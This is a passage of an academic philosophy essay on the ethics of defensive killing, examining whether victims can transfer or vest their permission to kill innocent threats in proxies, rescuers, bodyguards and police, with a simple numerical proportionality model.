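A soldier guarding a town may have to decide whether to kill an innocent threat to a child whose mother is far away. The stranger at the top of the well faces a similar decision when the victim shouts at him to fire. If the victim's prerogative is the only justification for the shot, the stranger may fire only if the victim can extend that prerogative to him.

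Bazargan-Forward (2019), in *Vesting Agent-Relative Permissions in a Proxy*, introduces the problem with a case that involves no killing. You and two strangers are drowning, and you can save either yourself or both of them. You are permitted to save yourself. Suppose instead that a woman on the pier has the only rope, so the choice is hers. The basic objection to letting her act for you is that your permission essentially refers to you, so it gives her no reason to do anything. Your life may matter more to you than the lives of two strangers, but she is choosing between one life and two. Davis objected in the same way to the idea that a third climber could rely on Alice's reason for tugging the rope.

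Asking for help does not obviously pass your permission to the person you ask. Your life already mattered to you, and calling out does not make it matter more to the woman on the pier. But some permissions can be passed on. A homeowner can authorise an estate agent to sell his house, whether or not she cares about the sale. A boxer may hit his opponent but cannot pass that permission to a friend in the crowd, because the opponent has agreed to take punches only from him. The dispute is over whether a victim's prerogative is more like the homeowner's permission or the boxer's.

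### Transferring the permission

Cécile Fabre argued in *Permissible Rescue Killings* (2009) that victims can transfer their permission to use force. *Necessity and Other-Defence* describes this ability as a power in Hohfeld's sense, an ability to change what people are permitted or required to do. A car owner exercises such a power when she lends you her car, since taking it without her agreement would have been theft. On Fabre's view, the victim of an attack can similarly give a helper permission to use force, and the helper needs that permission even when the attacker is a murderer.

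*Necessity and Other-Defence* takes the opposite view, that a rescuer's permission depends on the victim's right not to be harmed, and that the victim's own permission to fight is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. This seems the better account of a murderous attack. The murderer has lost his right not to be killed, so a helper doesn't need the victim to transfer a permission and may defend even a victim who is gagged. But this account doesn't permit the stranger at the well to harm the falling person unless the falling person is about to violate a right, which Quong denies.

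A power of transfer would therefore matter most when the threat is innocent. Fabre (2021), in *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force*, still agrees with Quong that personal prerogatives help explain why people may sometimes kill innocent threats. If the victim has only a prerogative, it is natural to look for something he could do to give the stranger permission too.

A literal transfer would be odd, however, because someone who transfers a ticket no longer has it, while the victim surely keeps his permission to fire when he calls for help. It is also unclear what the stranger would receive. Everyone is permitted to give their own life extra weight. If the victim passes on this permission unchanged, the stranger gets a permission to favour the stranger's own life, which he already had and which doesn't help him here. If he instead gets a permission to favour the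 victim's life, the content of the permission has changed, and we would have to explain how the victim's request changed it.

One possible explanation is that the victim's interest in surviving supports both the permission to kill and the power to pass it on. The permission is of little use to a victim who cannot reach a weapon, so an interest important enough to justify the killing might also justify enlisting help. But an interest can justify one way of protecting it without justifying every other way. For example, the starving prisoner may not eat the baby, even though his interest in surviving is just as great.

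### Vesting it in a proxy

Bazargan-Forward accepts that a victim can license a helper, but without transferring the permission. The victim, as principal, vests the permission in the helper, who acts on it as a proxy while the victim keeps it.

The account begins with the structure of rights in general. When you save yourself instead of the two strangers, you can demand that other people accept what you did, and your status as the person whose life was at stake entitles you to make that demand. The demand, the status and the protected conduct all belong to you. If the woman on the pier throws you the rope as your proxy, the protected conduct is hers, but you are still the one who can demand that others accept it, because the life at stake is yours.

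This is meant to answer the basic objection. The permission still refers to you, and the woman does not have to value your life more than the two strangers' lives. She only has to act on what you are entitled to. Lawyers similarly put a client's interests first without believing that those interests matter more than the other side's.

Vesting also differs from promising. If the woman had promised to save you, she would have an additional reason to do so, but a promise cannot cancel a duty she already owes to somebody else. Otherwise, any two people could make a forbidden act permissible by agreeing that one of them would do it. Fabre discusses Quong's example of a bodyguard who has agreed to protect you even at great cost to himself, and who therefore may not redirect a trolley from himself onto you. Fabre thinks the contract creates two separate obligations to you, one to bear greater costs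 in rescuing you and a more stringent one not to harm you. Neither reduces what the bodyguard owes to an innocent person who never signed the contract. Vesting might do more than a contract because it relies on a permission that the principal already has.

Bazargan-Forward sets three conditions for vesting: agreement, recognition and publicity. Agreement might be needed because a stranger should not be able to appoint himself as your proxy, and you should not be able to conscript him. Recognition might be needed because a man who shot the falling person for fun could otherwise claim the victim's permission later. Publicity might guard against the same abuse, since people could invent secret arrangements afterwards. At the well, a shout from the bottom and an answer from the top might be enough. Because the status remains the victim's, the stranger presumably could not appoint a proxy of his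 own without the victim's agreement.

A principal can also pass on only part of a permission. The woman in the earlier example, whose prerogative lets her count her own life six times over, might let a proxy count it only three times. The proxy could then save her instead of two strangers but not instead of four, although she could have saved herself instead of four.

Even if vesting is possible, people might have no right to do it. Bazargan-Forward argues that they do, using contractualism, which judges principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. A principle might let people save themselves instead of a larger number but never let anyone else do it for them. Someone who cannot swim could object that this principle makes her life depend on an ability that has nothing to do with how much her life matters to her.

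One objection to allowing proxies is that more people may die. Suppose three people know that one of them will have a proxy, who will be able to save either that person or the other two, but do not know which of them it will be. Each has a one in three chance of surviving if the proxy saves her principal, and a two in three chance if she saves the other two. If the three cared only about their chances, they would forbid vesting. But they would also forbid the original prerogative, since all three would have better chances under a rule that required anyone who could save either himself or the other two to save the two. Anyone who accepts prerogatives already thinks that people can reasonably care about something besides their chances.

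Bazargan-Forward accepts that fairness limits both who may hire a proxy and who may serve as one. Without such limits, the only lifeguard on a crowded beach could sell her services to one swimmer and then let two others drown whom she would otherwise have had to save. Similarly, a rich man could hire every strong swimmer in sight. The comparison with lawyers is less reassuring here, because in court the other side usually has a lawyer too, whereas a victim standing in a well can offer to hire the stranger and the person falling towards him cannot make a better offer.

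### Two people who save each other

The most appealing example of vesting involves two people in danger, each of whom can save the other but not himself. Together they could instead save ten strangers. If each had been able to save himself, his prerogative might have permitted him to do so rather than save the strangers. It seems harsh to say that both must die merely because each depends on the other for rescue.

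If the two save each other, ten other people will die, but the ten would also have died if the two had saved themselves. Their deaths are therefore an objection to the exchange only if they are also an objection to the ordinary prerogative, or if exchanging rescues is worse for some reason.

More seriously, we may not need vesting to explain the example. Each man's rescue depends on the bargain, so his own life is at stake when he pulls the other out. He could appeal to his own prerogative, as he could if he had to press a button to save himself.

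To remove this complication, suppose one rescue happens before the other. The man who is already safe must choose between his rescuer and several strangers, and his own life no longer depends on his choice. If he may still save his rescuer, vesting would explain why. But gratitude might explain it too, and many people will be less sure that he may. The stranger at the well is even further from the original example, since he was never in danger and owes the victim nothing.

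### From rescuing to killing

In all these cases the proxy only has to choose whom to save. Bazargan-Forward argues that a proxy may forgo a greater good for the principal's sake, but only suggests that the argument could extend to harming people. It would have to extend that far to cover the stranger at the well, who would be harming an innocent person.

Suppose, as before, that killing is four times worse than failing to save, and that the victim may count his own life six times over. If he vests all of this weight in the stranger, the stranger may kill one innocent person for him, because six is more than four. If he can vest only half, the stranger may give his life a weight of three, which is enough to save him instead of two others but not to kill anyone for him. Someone could therefore accept everything that Bazargan-Forward says about rescue and still forbid the stranger to fire,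 because the rescue cases do not establish how much of the weight a person can vest.

Nevertheless, a good example supports the extension. Suppose the victim has a ray gun but has broken both his hands, and a neighbour standing safely beside him could pull the trigger when he asks. People who think the victim may fire the gun himself will find it hard to believe that he must die because his hands are broken. The same gun would kill the falling person either way, and it can hardly matter much to her who fires it.

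But this reaction might depend on seeing the neighbour as a substitute for the victim's hands. The stranger at the top of the well has the only weapon, so until he agrees to help, the victim cannot kill the falling person, and she is going to live. The stranger's agreement exposes her to a danger that the victim could not have created alone. A defender of vesting can answer that whether a victim has a gun with him is also a matter of luck, and that nobody thinks an armed victim loses his permission for that reason.

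The stranger could also throw the gun down to the victim, who would then decide whether to fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many non-consequentialists think that causing harm directly is harder to justify than enabling someone else to cause it, so they might let the stranger supply the gun but not use it. But he would still need a reason to arm one innocent person against another, and Davis would deny that the stranger has an impartial one.

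The contractualist argument works differently with one victim and one falling person than it does in the water. Exactly one of them will die whatever the stranger does, so vesting would not increase the number of deaths. The falling person can complain that somebody who is in no danger will kill her, and the victim can complain that he will die because he has no weapon or cannot use one. To decide which complaint is stronger, a contractualist has to know how much worse it is for the stranger to kill than to stand by, and the argument from rescue does not settle that.

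Fabre reports a related doubt about Quong's bodyguard argument, which she credits to Frowe. The argument assumes that victims and their rescuers both have an agent-relative permission to kill innocent bystanders as a side effect. Fabre calls this assumption controversial. Someone could accept that victims have this permission and still doubt that it extends to rescuers.

Frowe rejects vesting for the simpler reason that she thinks there are no prerogatives to vest. Her agent-neutral account of rescue might still allow some people to have others rescue them. Suppose you own the only lifeboat and will die without it. If you do not have to give it up, an employee who steers it to you does not deprive the drowning strangers of anything they could claim. But the employee would be relying on your ownership of the boat, not on any extra weight your life has. Owning a ray gun does not entitle anyone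 to fire it at an innocent person, so this argument would not help the stranger at the well.

### When the threat need not submit

Quong's and Bazargan-Forward's views can be combined, but the combination is an extrapolation and has its own problem. On Bazargan-Forward's account, a principal demands that others accept the proxy's conduct. The drowning strangers have no right that you die to save them, so no right of theirs conflicts with your demand. But the falling person still has her right not to be killed if Quong is correct, and she has no duty to hold still. The victim cannot demand that she submit to his own shot, so it is hard to see how he could demand that she submit to a stranger's.

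Perhaps the victim demands only that other people not condemn the shot as wrong. He would then vest in the stranger a permission with the same limits as his own. The stranger would be permitted to fire, but the falling person would be permitted to resist him, and she could vest her own prerogative in someone who would resist on her behalf. Somebody would also owe compensation for her death, and it would seem fairest for the victim to pay it, because he survived and the stranger was acting on his permission.

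The falling person has separate rights against the victim and against the stranger, and either right could exist without the other. In the boxing example, the boxer gives up his right against his opponent but keeps it against everyone else. So even if the victim's prerogative outweighs the falling person's right not to be killed by him, it may not outweigh her right not to be killed by the stranger.

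A defender of vesting could point out that lesser-evil justifications are not limited in this way. If saving five people outweighs the workman's right against the engineer, it also outweighs his right against anyone else at the switch. But five lives have the same weight for everyone, while the victim's life has extra weight only from his own point of view. The comparison therefore helps only if a proxy may act from that point of view, and the basic objection was that a proxy may not. The case of the broken hands supports vesting better because it doesn't depend on any theory of how a proxy acquires the extra weight.

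### Estate agents and soldiers

If the stranger's shot counted as the victim's own act, the victim's prerogative would cover it, and nobody would have to explain how a reason about his life could justify somebody else's act. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, describes relationships in which one person's act counts as something like another's own. A landlord who sells a property through an estate agent is the author of the sale, as long as the agent stays within the limits of the authorisation.

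But Garcia-Godinez does not think that people can kill by proxy. If Brian kills Scott on my orders, I cannot have authorised the killing, because nobody may authorise it, though people may say loosely that I killed Scott by proxy. A mafia boss who "authorises" a murder only assigns a task within a criminal organisation. Garcia-Godinez compares this to a board game in which one player authorises another to buy a country. The authorisation gives nobody a claim to the country once the game is over.

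These examples involve killings that are wrong whoever commits them. The victim in the well is different if he has a prerogative, because he may kill the falling person himself. Garcia-Godinez's distinction between powers and permissions is more relevant. The landlord has a power to transfer ownership of the property, and the agent exercises that power for him. Leow (2019), in *Understanding Agency*, similarly defines a legal agent as someone who can use one or more of the powers of the person she acts for. The victim has only a permission to do something to the falling person, not a power over her that a stranger could exercise.

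Garcia-Godinez accepts that one person may be able to vest a personal permission in another, and mentions Bazargan-Forward's account, but classes this as vicarious agency, not proxy agency. The stranger who fires would then be the author of the killing. Vesting might still justify the killing, but the familiar examples of estate agents and lawyers would be little evidence of that. Garcia-Godinez also requires a proxy to be an agent and not a mere instrument, which matters for AI systems.

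The proposal most relevant to the soldier defending other people's children concerns authorisation by a whole community. Lazar, in *Authorization and The Morality of War*, argues that authorisation allows reasons to transfer from the members of a community to the people who fight for them, which makes a war more likely to be proportionate. Fighting without authorisation counts morally against the war. If democracies are better than other states and groups at obtaining authorisation, some wars will be proportionate only when democracies fight them.

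Lazar thinks that the reasons themselves can transfer to the proxy, whereas vesting a permission leaves the proxy's own reasons unchanged. Together with his earlier argument about associative duties, this could mean that a childless soldier acquires the special reasons that parents have to protect their children.

McMahan thought that partiality could justify killing a bystander, if at all, only in the closest relationships. But nearly every child has a parent who would authorise a soldier to protect them. If a parent's reasons transfer in full, the soldier may do for each child whatever that child's parent may do, and the restriction to close relationships rules out little. Lazar could avoid this by holding that reasons lose some weight when they transfer. He would then need to say how much, as Bazargan-Forward does for partial vesting.

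### Victims who refuse help

Suppose the victim in the well shouts to the stranger not to fire. Most writers who have considered such refusals think they can affect whether a third party may defend the victim, even when the attacker is a murderer. Parry first considers a rule that third parties may defend people only if those people consent, but he rejects it because it would forbid defending a sleeping victim. The better rule is that the victim must not have validly refused. Doctors follow a similar rule when they treat an unconscious patient who has left no instructions against treatment.

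This version suits people who regard refusal as a veto, but it is awkward for those who think the helper's permission comes from the victim, because an unconscious victim has not transferred or vested anything. Fabre could presume that the victim would have transferred the permission if he had been awake. A legal parallel is Leow's claim that the necessity of protecting a principal's interests can sometimes justify an agent's power. For example, a ship's master can agree to a salvage contract on the owner's behalf. But the owner pays for the salvage himself, whereas acting on the presumption about the victim would kill someone else, the falling person. Bazargan-Forward's condition of agreement appears to rule out relying on this presumption unless the victim made an arrangement in advance.

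If the victim is awake and refuses, no permission passes to the stranger on Fabre's view, and on Bazargan-Forward's the two have no agreement. A victim who had already appointed a proxy could presumably change his mind, because the permission was still his. David Clark's *Refusing Protection* (2023), which the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, offers a different explanation. An attacker is liable because of the victim's rights, so the victim can restore the attacker's right not to be harmed by refusing protection. This could explain why a rescuer may not shoot a murderer whose victim objects. It doesn't apply to a falling person if she never lost that right, but Thomson, who thinks she did, could use it.

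Parry bases the veto on the victim's control over his own good. Other people may not use your body or property without your authorisation, and Parry thinks they also may not justify their actions by appealing to your good if you have validly refused the benefit. Shooting the attacker might then wrong you even if it did not wrong the attacker. Refusing help does not mean consenting to the harm. If you agreed to a boxing match, your opponent would not wrong you by hitting you, whereas the pacifist in the lift still has his right that the murderer not kill him and only forbids one way of protecting it.

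A refusal counts only if it is valid, which requires that the victim knows enough about the situation and that nobody has coerced him. If he tells the stranger not to fire because he wrongly believes that the falling person will miss him, the stranger can presumably disregard the refusal. Parry leaves room for the view that people cannot validly refuse for immoral or merely silly reasons.

Some philosophers doubt that victims have so much control. According to an objection from Lazar's article, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a victim's life has agent-neutral value, so anyone may act to preserve it, whatever the victim wants. Others think there is a reason to prevent wrongful attacks apart from the victim's welfare, perhaps because wrongdoing is bad in itself or bad for the wrongdoer.

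Neither objection helps much when the threat is innocent. The falling person's life has agent-neutral value too, so the stranger has as much reason to hold back and preserve it as to fire and preserve the victim's. And if the falling person is doing nothing wrong, the stranger has no wrongdoing to prevent. The victim's refusal should therefore be harder to override in the well case than in the lift case, even for people who are sceptical about a victim's veto.

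Cases with several victims are more complicated. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, a man is beating his five adult children, and you could stop him by harming him. Four of them refuse your help and one accepts it. Many people think you may still intervene, and some infer that refusals matter only if every victim refuses. Parry agrees that you may intervene in this example, because protecting one of the children would be enough to justify harming the father. But suppose five people are in the lift, and the grenade that stops the murderer will also kill an innocent bystander. If saving five people would justify the bystander's death but saving four would not, Parry thinks you may not throw the grenade if even one of the five refuses.

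This lets one person block the rescue of four others who want to live. One objection is that victims have a duty to help save one another, so they have no right to refuse. Parry replies that victims in such cases have no duty to accept defence, or even a moral reason to accept it. This is hard to believe when the fifth person would lose nothing by accepting and would save the other four, but easier to believe when accepting would violate that person's deepest convictions, as it would for the pacifist.

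Vesting could weaken this veto when the threat is innocent. In the earlier case of two victims in the well, one victim's refusal removed the stranger's lesser-evil justification, but the other victim kept his prerogative. If the second victim can vest that prerogative in the stranger, the stranger may fire as his proxy despite the first victim's refusal. The bystander beside the lift would be safer, because a prerogative that does not let a victim kill a bystander to save himself cannot let his proxy do so either.

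## How much harm may each kind of defender impose?

Suppose the stranger at the top of the well also has a long pole that can push the falling woman aside, so that she misses the victim and gets a few bruises. Hardly anyone would say that he needs a special relationship with the victim, or the victim's authorisation, to do this. The woman keeps her right against being bruised, but bruising her to save the victim's life is the lesser evil. Most people would probably still let him use the pole if it would break her arm, though more would hesitate if it would blind her. If it would kill her, Thomson would still permit it, while Davis would ask for a reason that the stranger does not seem to have. Victims and strangers therefore have much the same permission to impose small harms, and the dispute begins as the harm imposed approaches the harm averted.

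### An illustrative model

A simple inequality shows how the limits could differ. Suppose a defender may use force against a nonliable person only if

w × harm averted ≥ c × harm imposed.

Here w is the extra weight that the defender may give to the victim's interests, and c is the extra weight of harming a nonliable person. Harms are measured in deaths, so an injury a tenth as bad as dying counts as 0.1. Let c be 4, and let the victim count his own life five times over. Bazargan-Forward stipulated five for people who save themselves instead of helping others, so it is not evidence about when people may kill.

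| Defender | Weight (w) | Most harm the defender may impose to save one life | May the defender kill one innocent threat to save one life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 5 | 1.25 deaths | Yes |
| Proxy with half the victim's weight | 2.5 | 0.625 of a death | No |
| Unrelated stranger | 1 | 0.25 of a death | No |

The victim may kill one innocent threat but not two, because each death counts as four and his own life counts as five. A stranger may impose at most a quarter of the harm he averts, so he may kill one person only to save at least four. The proxy may injure the falling woman much more seriously than a stranger may, but he may not kill her. He could kill her if two victims each vested half their weight in him, because their lives would together count as five. A mother acting on her own prerogative could kill to save her son only if she may give his life at least four times the normal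 weight.

Who is right about the stranger depends largely on the value of c. If c is 1 or less, the stranger may kill one innocent threat to save one victim, as Thomson believes. If c is more than 5, not even the victim may kill the threat, as McMahan believes. Davis's view that the victim may fire but the stranger may not holds only if c is between 1 and 5.

Rodin (2011) offers some precedent for this approach in *Justifying Harm*. He explains both liability and lesser-evil justifications as proportionality relations among the same variables, although he thinks the relation differs between the two. But the model used here leaves a lot out. It has no means principle, so it would permit the starving prisoner to eat the baby. It also adds up harms to different people, so it would permit a stranger to kill somebody to prevent enough broken wrists. And c is probably not a single number, since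 it may be higher for intentional killing, as with a ray gun, than for killing as a side effect, as with a diverted trolley.

### Threats who are slightly responsible

McMahan thinks the careful driver whose car goes out of control is responsible enough to be liable to be killed. Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, proposes a less severe view, on which the harm to which people are liable depends on how responsible they are. (Bazargan now publishes as Bazargan-Forward.)

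Suppose the driver is 5 per cent responsible for threatening a pedestrian's life. On this view she is liable to no more harm than a fully culpable attacker who threatens something 5 per cent as bad as death, perhaps a broken wrist. Nobody may kill an attacker to prevent a broken wrist, so the driver is not liable to be killed. But higher stakes can make up for low responsibility. If a careful driver's volatile cargo threatens twenty people's lives and she is 5 per cent responsible, Bazargan thinks she is liable to the same harm as someone fully responsible for threatening one life. Anyone may then kill her if nothing less will save them.

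When only one pedestrian is in danger, the driver's partial liability justifies only part of the harm of killing the driver. Bazargan argues that the rest is justified as the lesser evil, which makes his account a hybrid. His illustrative figures show how difficult it is to combine the two justifications. If full culpability multiplies liability by ten, the driver is liable to ten times 5 per cent of the threatened harm, or half a death. If a death takes away sixty years of life, the driver is liable to lose thirty of them, and the lesser-evil justification has to cover the other thirty. Suppose that preventing harm can justify inflicting it on a nonliable person only when the harm prevented is ten times as great. Killing the driver would then have to save 300 years of life, but the pedestrian has only sixty to lose.

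Bazargan's solution is to give less weight to the harm the driver would suffer beyond what she is liable to, because it is fairer for her to bear this excess than for a pedestrian who has no responsibility. This may seem to count her responsibility twice, first to make her partly liable and then to discount the excess. He replies that whoever dies will suffer more than they are liable to, but the pedestrian would have a second complaint, that someone more responsible escaped. This gives a reason for some discount, but on these figures the discount must remove four-fifths of the excess harm's weight to reduce the required ratio from ten to two, and Bazargan gives no argument that it is that large.

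If the discount is large enough, the justification is agent-neutral, so a stranger may kill the driver to save the pedestrian. This justification does not extend to a stranger killing the falling woman. She bears no responsibility, so she is not even partly liable and there is no reason to discount the harm to her.

The stranger's permission also depends on how the pedestrian behaved. Bazargan thinks that if she knew the street was dangerous and crossed it anyway to buy an ice cream, the difference in responsibility between her and the driver may be too small for a stranger to be permitted to kill the driver. He reaches the same verdict about a paramedic who loses control of an ambulance, since everyone benefits from ambulances and can be taken to accept the risk. In both cases, a pedestrian with a prerogative might still be permitted to defend herself, although a stranger would not be permitted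 to defend her.

Critics of the approach point out that ordinary pedestrians also know cars are dangerous. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, answers by moving the accident to a poor village where cars are rare, so a villager who goes for a walk takes almost no risk. This answer works for the village but leaves doubt about a busy city street, where a stranger is more likely to face the choice.

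The hybrid account treats the driver as a victim even when killing her is justified, because part of the harm infringes her rights. Bazargan therefore thinks her estate has a claim to compensation for that part. If people may resist justified infringements of their right to life, she may also fight back, whether the pedestrian or a stranger attacks her.

### Several threats at once

If two innocent people are falling towards the victim and each will kill him, then under the model he may not vaporise both. On Thomson's account, the number should make no difference, because each of them lacks a right not to be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Frances Kamm's general reasoning that if killing each wrongdoer is proportionate when considered alone, killing all of them is proportionate too. This is easier to accept when the threats are a gang of murderers than when they are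 a dozen innocent people whom the wind has blown into a well.

A prerogative with a fixed weight sets a limit, which counts in its favour. But the limit seems, oddly, to depend on timing. If the two people fell an hour apart, the victim could apparently shoot both, because each time he would be weighing only one death against his own life. To avoid this, a proponent of prerogatives would have to include the first death when weighing the second shot.

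Slightly responsible threats raise the same problem. According to Bazargan, virtually everyone agrees that a pedestrian may not kill several careful drivers who independently endanger her life. McMahan's explanation is that each driver killed bears more than her fair share of the harm, and that these residual injustices add up until they outweigh the pedestrian's claim. Bazargan objects that if the drivers are liable to be killed, as McMahan believes, killing them leaves no injustice to add up. The hybrid account avoids this difficulty because it holds that each killing infringes a right.

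However, it does not determine how many drivers are too many. In the example above, each driver's excess harm is half a death. If the discount reduces the required ratio to two, the pedestrian or a stranger may kill only one driver. If it reduces the ratio to a half, they may kill four. Anyone who wants to permit one killing and forbid the second must choose the discount to get that result.

Sometimes a defender can stop several threats by harming only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two equally culpable attackers, either of whom will give up if the victim disables the other. Disabling the first takes ten units of harm and disabling the second takes twenty, so necessity requires the victim to disable the first. The same reasoning should apply if two climbers roped together are falling onto a victim and a stranger could stop both by injuring either one.

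### When another defender could do less harm

The necessity requirement is harder to apply when two defenders have different means of stopping the same threat. Suppose one could stop an attack by inflicting five or ten units of harm, and another could stop it by inflicting three. In *Necessity and Other-Defence*, Linda Eggert distinguishes two ways of applying the requirement. An agent-centred version considers only the defender's own options, so it allows the first defender to inflict five units. A target-centred version considers everyone's options, so it allows only three units.

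Eggert defends the target-centred version with a variation on the careful driver case. The pedestrian can save himself only by blowing up the car with a grenade, which will kill the driver. A rescuer can press a button that raises spike strips from the road, which will burst the tyres and only injure her. Eggert concludes that if the rescuer can and will press the button, the pedestrian may not throw the grenade, even if the driver's choice to drive would otherwise have made her liable to be killed.

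Eggert argues that the purpose of defensive force is to prevent harm, not to punish, so there is no reason to inflict more harm than the situation requires. What a defender needs to do already depends on facts outside his control, such as whether he has a weapon or how easily the attacker can be hurt. She sees no principled reason to ignore the fact that someone else is about to stop the threat.

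Eggert applies this argument to liability and lesser-evil justifications, but it seems at least as strong when the victim relies on a prerogative. If the stranger at the top of the well is about to catch the falling woman in a net, the extra weight the victim may give his own life is no reason for him to vaporise her, because he will survive anyway. One could object that defending oneself has special value, for instance because it vindicates one's honour. Eggert doubts that honour is always at stake, and argues that vindicating it would in any case be a further goal of the defence, not a reason to use a more harmful means of survival. The appeal to honour is especially weak against someone who is merely falling, since she has not insulted anyone.

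A rescuer may also be permitted to act when the victim is not. In one of Eggert's cases, a man on a trolley track could save himself only by diverting the trolley onto five people, so he must let it hit him. A rescuer, however, can divert it onto a third track, where it will only bruise somebody. She must do so, because she can save him easily and with little harm to others.

Eggert's requirement covers only different ways of saving the same victim. If a rescuer can save one person by killing a villain or another by breaking a different villain's finger, but cannot do both, Eggert thinks the rescuer may toss a coin to give each victim an equal chance. Kieran Oberman argues instead, in *Killing and Rescuing* (2020), that a chance to rescue different people can make a killing unnecessary. Eggert's appeal to equal chances has some force when the person who would die is a villain, but much less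 when that person is innocent. A stranger who could either vaporise the falling woman or pull a drowning man out of a nearby river would have a strong reason not to kill her. The victim's mother could reply that saving another life is no substitute for saving her son's, but an impartial stranger could not.

### Waiting for a rescuer who may not come

Victims often cannot tell whether anyone will help. Eggert therefore distinguishes what is permissible given all the facts from what is permissible given the defender's evidence. If a rescuer is about to intervene but the victim cannot know this, the victim's more harmful defence is unnecessary given the facts but may be permissible given his evidence.

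Cases are harder when the victim thinks help will probably come. Eggert does not say how likely help must be before he has to wait for it, but she thinks this depends on how serious the harms on each side are. Suppose a trolley will kill a man unless he diverts it and breaks a bystander's leg, and a rescuer will probably stop it harmlessly in time. Eggert thinks he need not wait. If the trolley would only break both his legs, and diverting it would break the bystander's foot, he may have to risk waiting, partly because he would recover and could receive compensation.

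The model can represent this by counting only the chance that the rescuer will fail. Suppose that chance is one in ten and a broken leg is a twentieth as bad as death. In the first case, the man's risk counts as 0.5 and the bystander's leg as 0.2, so he may divert the trolley. In the second, suppose his two broken legs would be 0.1 times as bad as death and the bystander's foot injury 0.03 times as bad. His risk then counts as 0.05 and her injury as 0.12, so he must wait. These results match Eggert's verdicts, although the calculation doesn't include compensation.

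In the well case, they are much more demanding. If the stranger is trying to catch the falling woman in a net, the victim's life counts for five but firing counts as four, so the victim may fire only if the net has at least an 80 per cent chance of failing. Many people will think this asks too much of a man who is about to die. A proponent of prerogatives could give the victim's life more weight, but a victim who may count his own life as forty may also kill ten innocent people to save it.

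Eggert argues that a victim who can persuade a rescuer to use a less harmful method may be required to try, unless trying would be too great a burden on him. So before the victim fires, he should at least shout to the stranger to use the net.

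## What may bodyguards and police do to innocent threats?

Suppose a man in a psychotic episode believes a singer is a demon and runs at her with a knife outside a theatre. Her bodyguard and a police officer are close enough to shoot him, and only a fatal shot will stop him in time. The bodyguard has agreed to put the singer's safety first, while the officer has a duty to protect the public, including the man with the knife.

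If Thomson is right, the bodyguard and the police officer may each shoot the man, because anyone may. On the responsibility account, normally neither may shoot, because people who threaten others due to temporary delusions or mental illness keep their usual rights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The bodyguard's contract and the officer's position matter most if the singer may kill the man to save herself but an unrelated stranger may not, because the bodyguard and the officer would then need a justification that the stranger lacks.

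### The bodyguard's contract

If a bodyguard is permitted to shoot an innocent threat armed with a knife, his contract probably obliges him to do so, whereas a stranger could choose not to intervene. But the contract cannot give the bodyguard that permission by reducing what he owes the man with the knife, who never agreed to it.

The contract might instead show that the singer has vested her own permission in the bodyguard. The philosopher Seumas Miller draws a related distinction in *Shooting to Kill* (2016). He argues that people cannot transfer the right to kill in self-defence, because they have it simply as human beings, but allows that they may be able to delegate the exercise of such rights while keeping them.

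Under Miller's own theory, the bodyguard has little permission to harm an innocent attacker. Miller thinks each person has a separate right against every other person, so a murderer who attacked the singer would suspend his right not to be killed by her but keep his right not to be killed by her bodyguard. The bodyguard could override that right because he would be choosing between an innocent life and a guilty one. But an attacker suspends his right only if he is responsible for his intention to kill. The man outside the theatre presumably is not, so he keeps his right even against the singer, and the bodyguard is choosing between two innocent lives. In such cases, Miller lets victims give their own lives extra weight but normally requires third parties to be impartial.

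He is inconsistent about the victim's position. He first calls it permissible for such victims to favour themselves, then in the same paragraph calls it excusable for them to kill. If killing is only excusable, the singer has no permission for her bodyguard to exercise.

The bodyguard could also step in front of the singer, which would put his own life in danger and give him a prerogative of his own. That prerogative would not permit him to kill the man, because he could save himself by stepping aside again. Killing the man would be necessary only to save the singer. If the man would chase the bodyguard wherever he went, the bodyguard would be a victim like any other, and his contract would make no difference.

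### When the officer defends someone else

Miller thinks that everyone has some obligation to defend other people's lives, but that police officers have a stricter one because of their role. Passers-by need to act only when there are no police to do it, and they don't have to take the same risks.

The officer cannot decide whether to shoot from this duty alone, because she owes protection to both people. In Miller's example of impartiality, five careful workers are jointly driving a train that is about to leave the rails and kill a pedestrian. A third party could save the pedestrian only by destroying the train with a rocket, which would kill all five. Miller thinks the third party may not fire, though he suggests the pedestrian need not be so impartial. The impartial choice is clear in this case because five lives outnumber one. Outside the theatre there is one life on each side, and the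 officer faces the same problem as the stranger at the top of the well.

The police exist to stop people from breaking the law, and Miller thinks they may sometimes kill to uphold it, even when nobody's life depends on it. But this power does not justify the officer in shooting the man with the knife, even though only he is breaking the law. In one of Miller's examples, a man has murdered his wife and will harm nobody else if the police let him go, but he will shoot at them if they try to arrest him. Miller thinks they may kill him if there is no other way to prevent his escape, partly because he is to blame for leaving them only two options, killing him and letting him go. The man with the knife is not responsible for what he does, so he is not to blame for the officer's dilemma.

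If Thomson is right, however, the officer may have to shoot. Miller argues that if an attacker has no right not to be killed and the victim does have one, a third party must kill the attacker, whereas the victim may choose not to defend themselves. He concludes that victims and third parties are in different moral positions, contrary to what Thomson supposed. Thomson could answer that killing is terrible to have to do, and that strangers may therefore decline. This answer is less convincing for an officer who has taken a job that may require it. If anyone may shoot the man, the officer's job, like the bodyguard's contract, could turn that permission into a duty.

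Psychosis may also reduce a person's responsibility without removing it. On a view like Bazargan's, the man would then be liable to less harm than a fully culpable attacker. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Quong's objection to such views, which compares a mugger who has no excuse with one who acts under mild coercion. Quong finds it counterintuitive that a victim could use more force against the first, and concludes that the limit on force depends on the importance of the right under attack. If he is correct, the officer does not need to judge how ill the man is, provided that the man is responsible to some degree. This would help officers, who cannot assess a person's psychiatric condition in a few seconds. But the force they may use would then depend heavily on whether the man was slightly responsible or not responsible at all, which is probably the hardest thing to judge.

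### When the officer's own life is in danger

*Defensive Killing by Police* (Page 2023) cites a finding by the criminologist Franklin Zimring that in over 95 per cent of killings by American police, officers used force to protect officers' lives. The figure does not separate self-defence from the defence of colleagues.

Miller holds that officers keep the same right of self-defence as everyone else. But he argues that an officer who could safely drive away is not killing in self-defence, because she does not need to kill to survive. So her reason for staying must be part of the justification. If the singer is in danger, she has a strong reason to stay. If the man is instead alone in his flat and will attack only people who come in, the officer might go in to protect him because she fears that he will hurt himself, but killing him would defeat that purpose.

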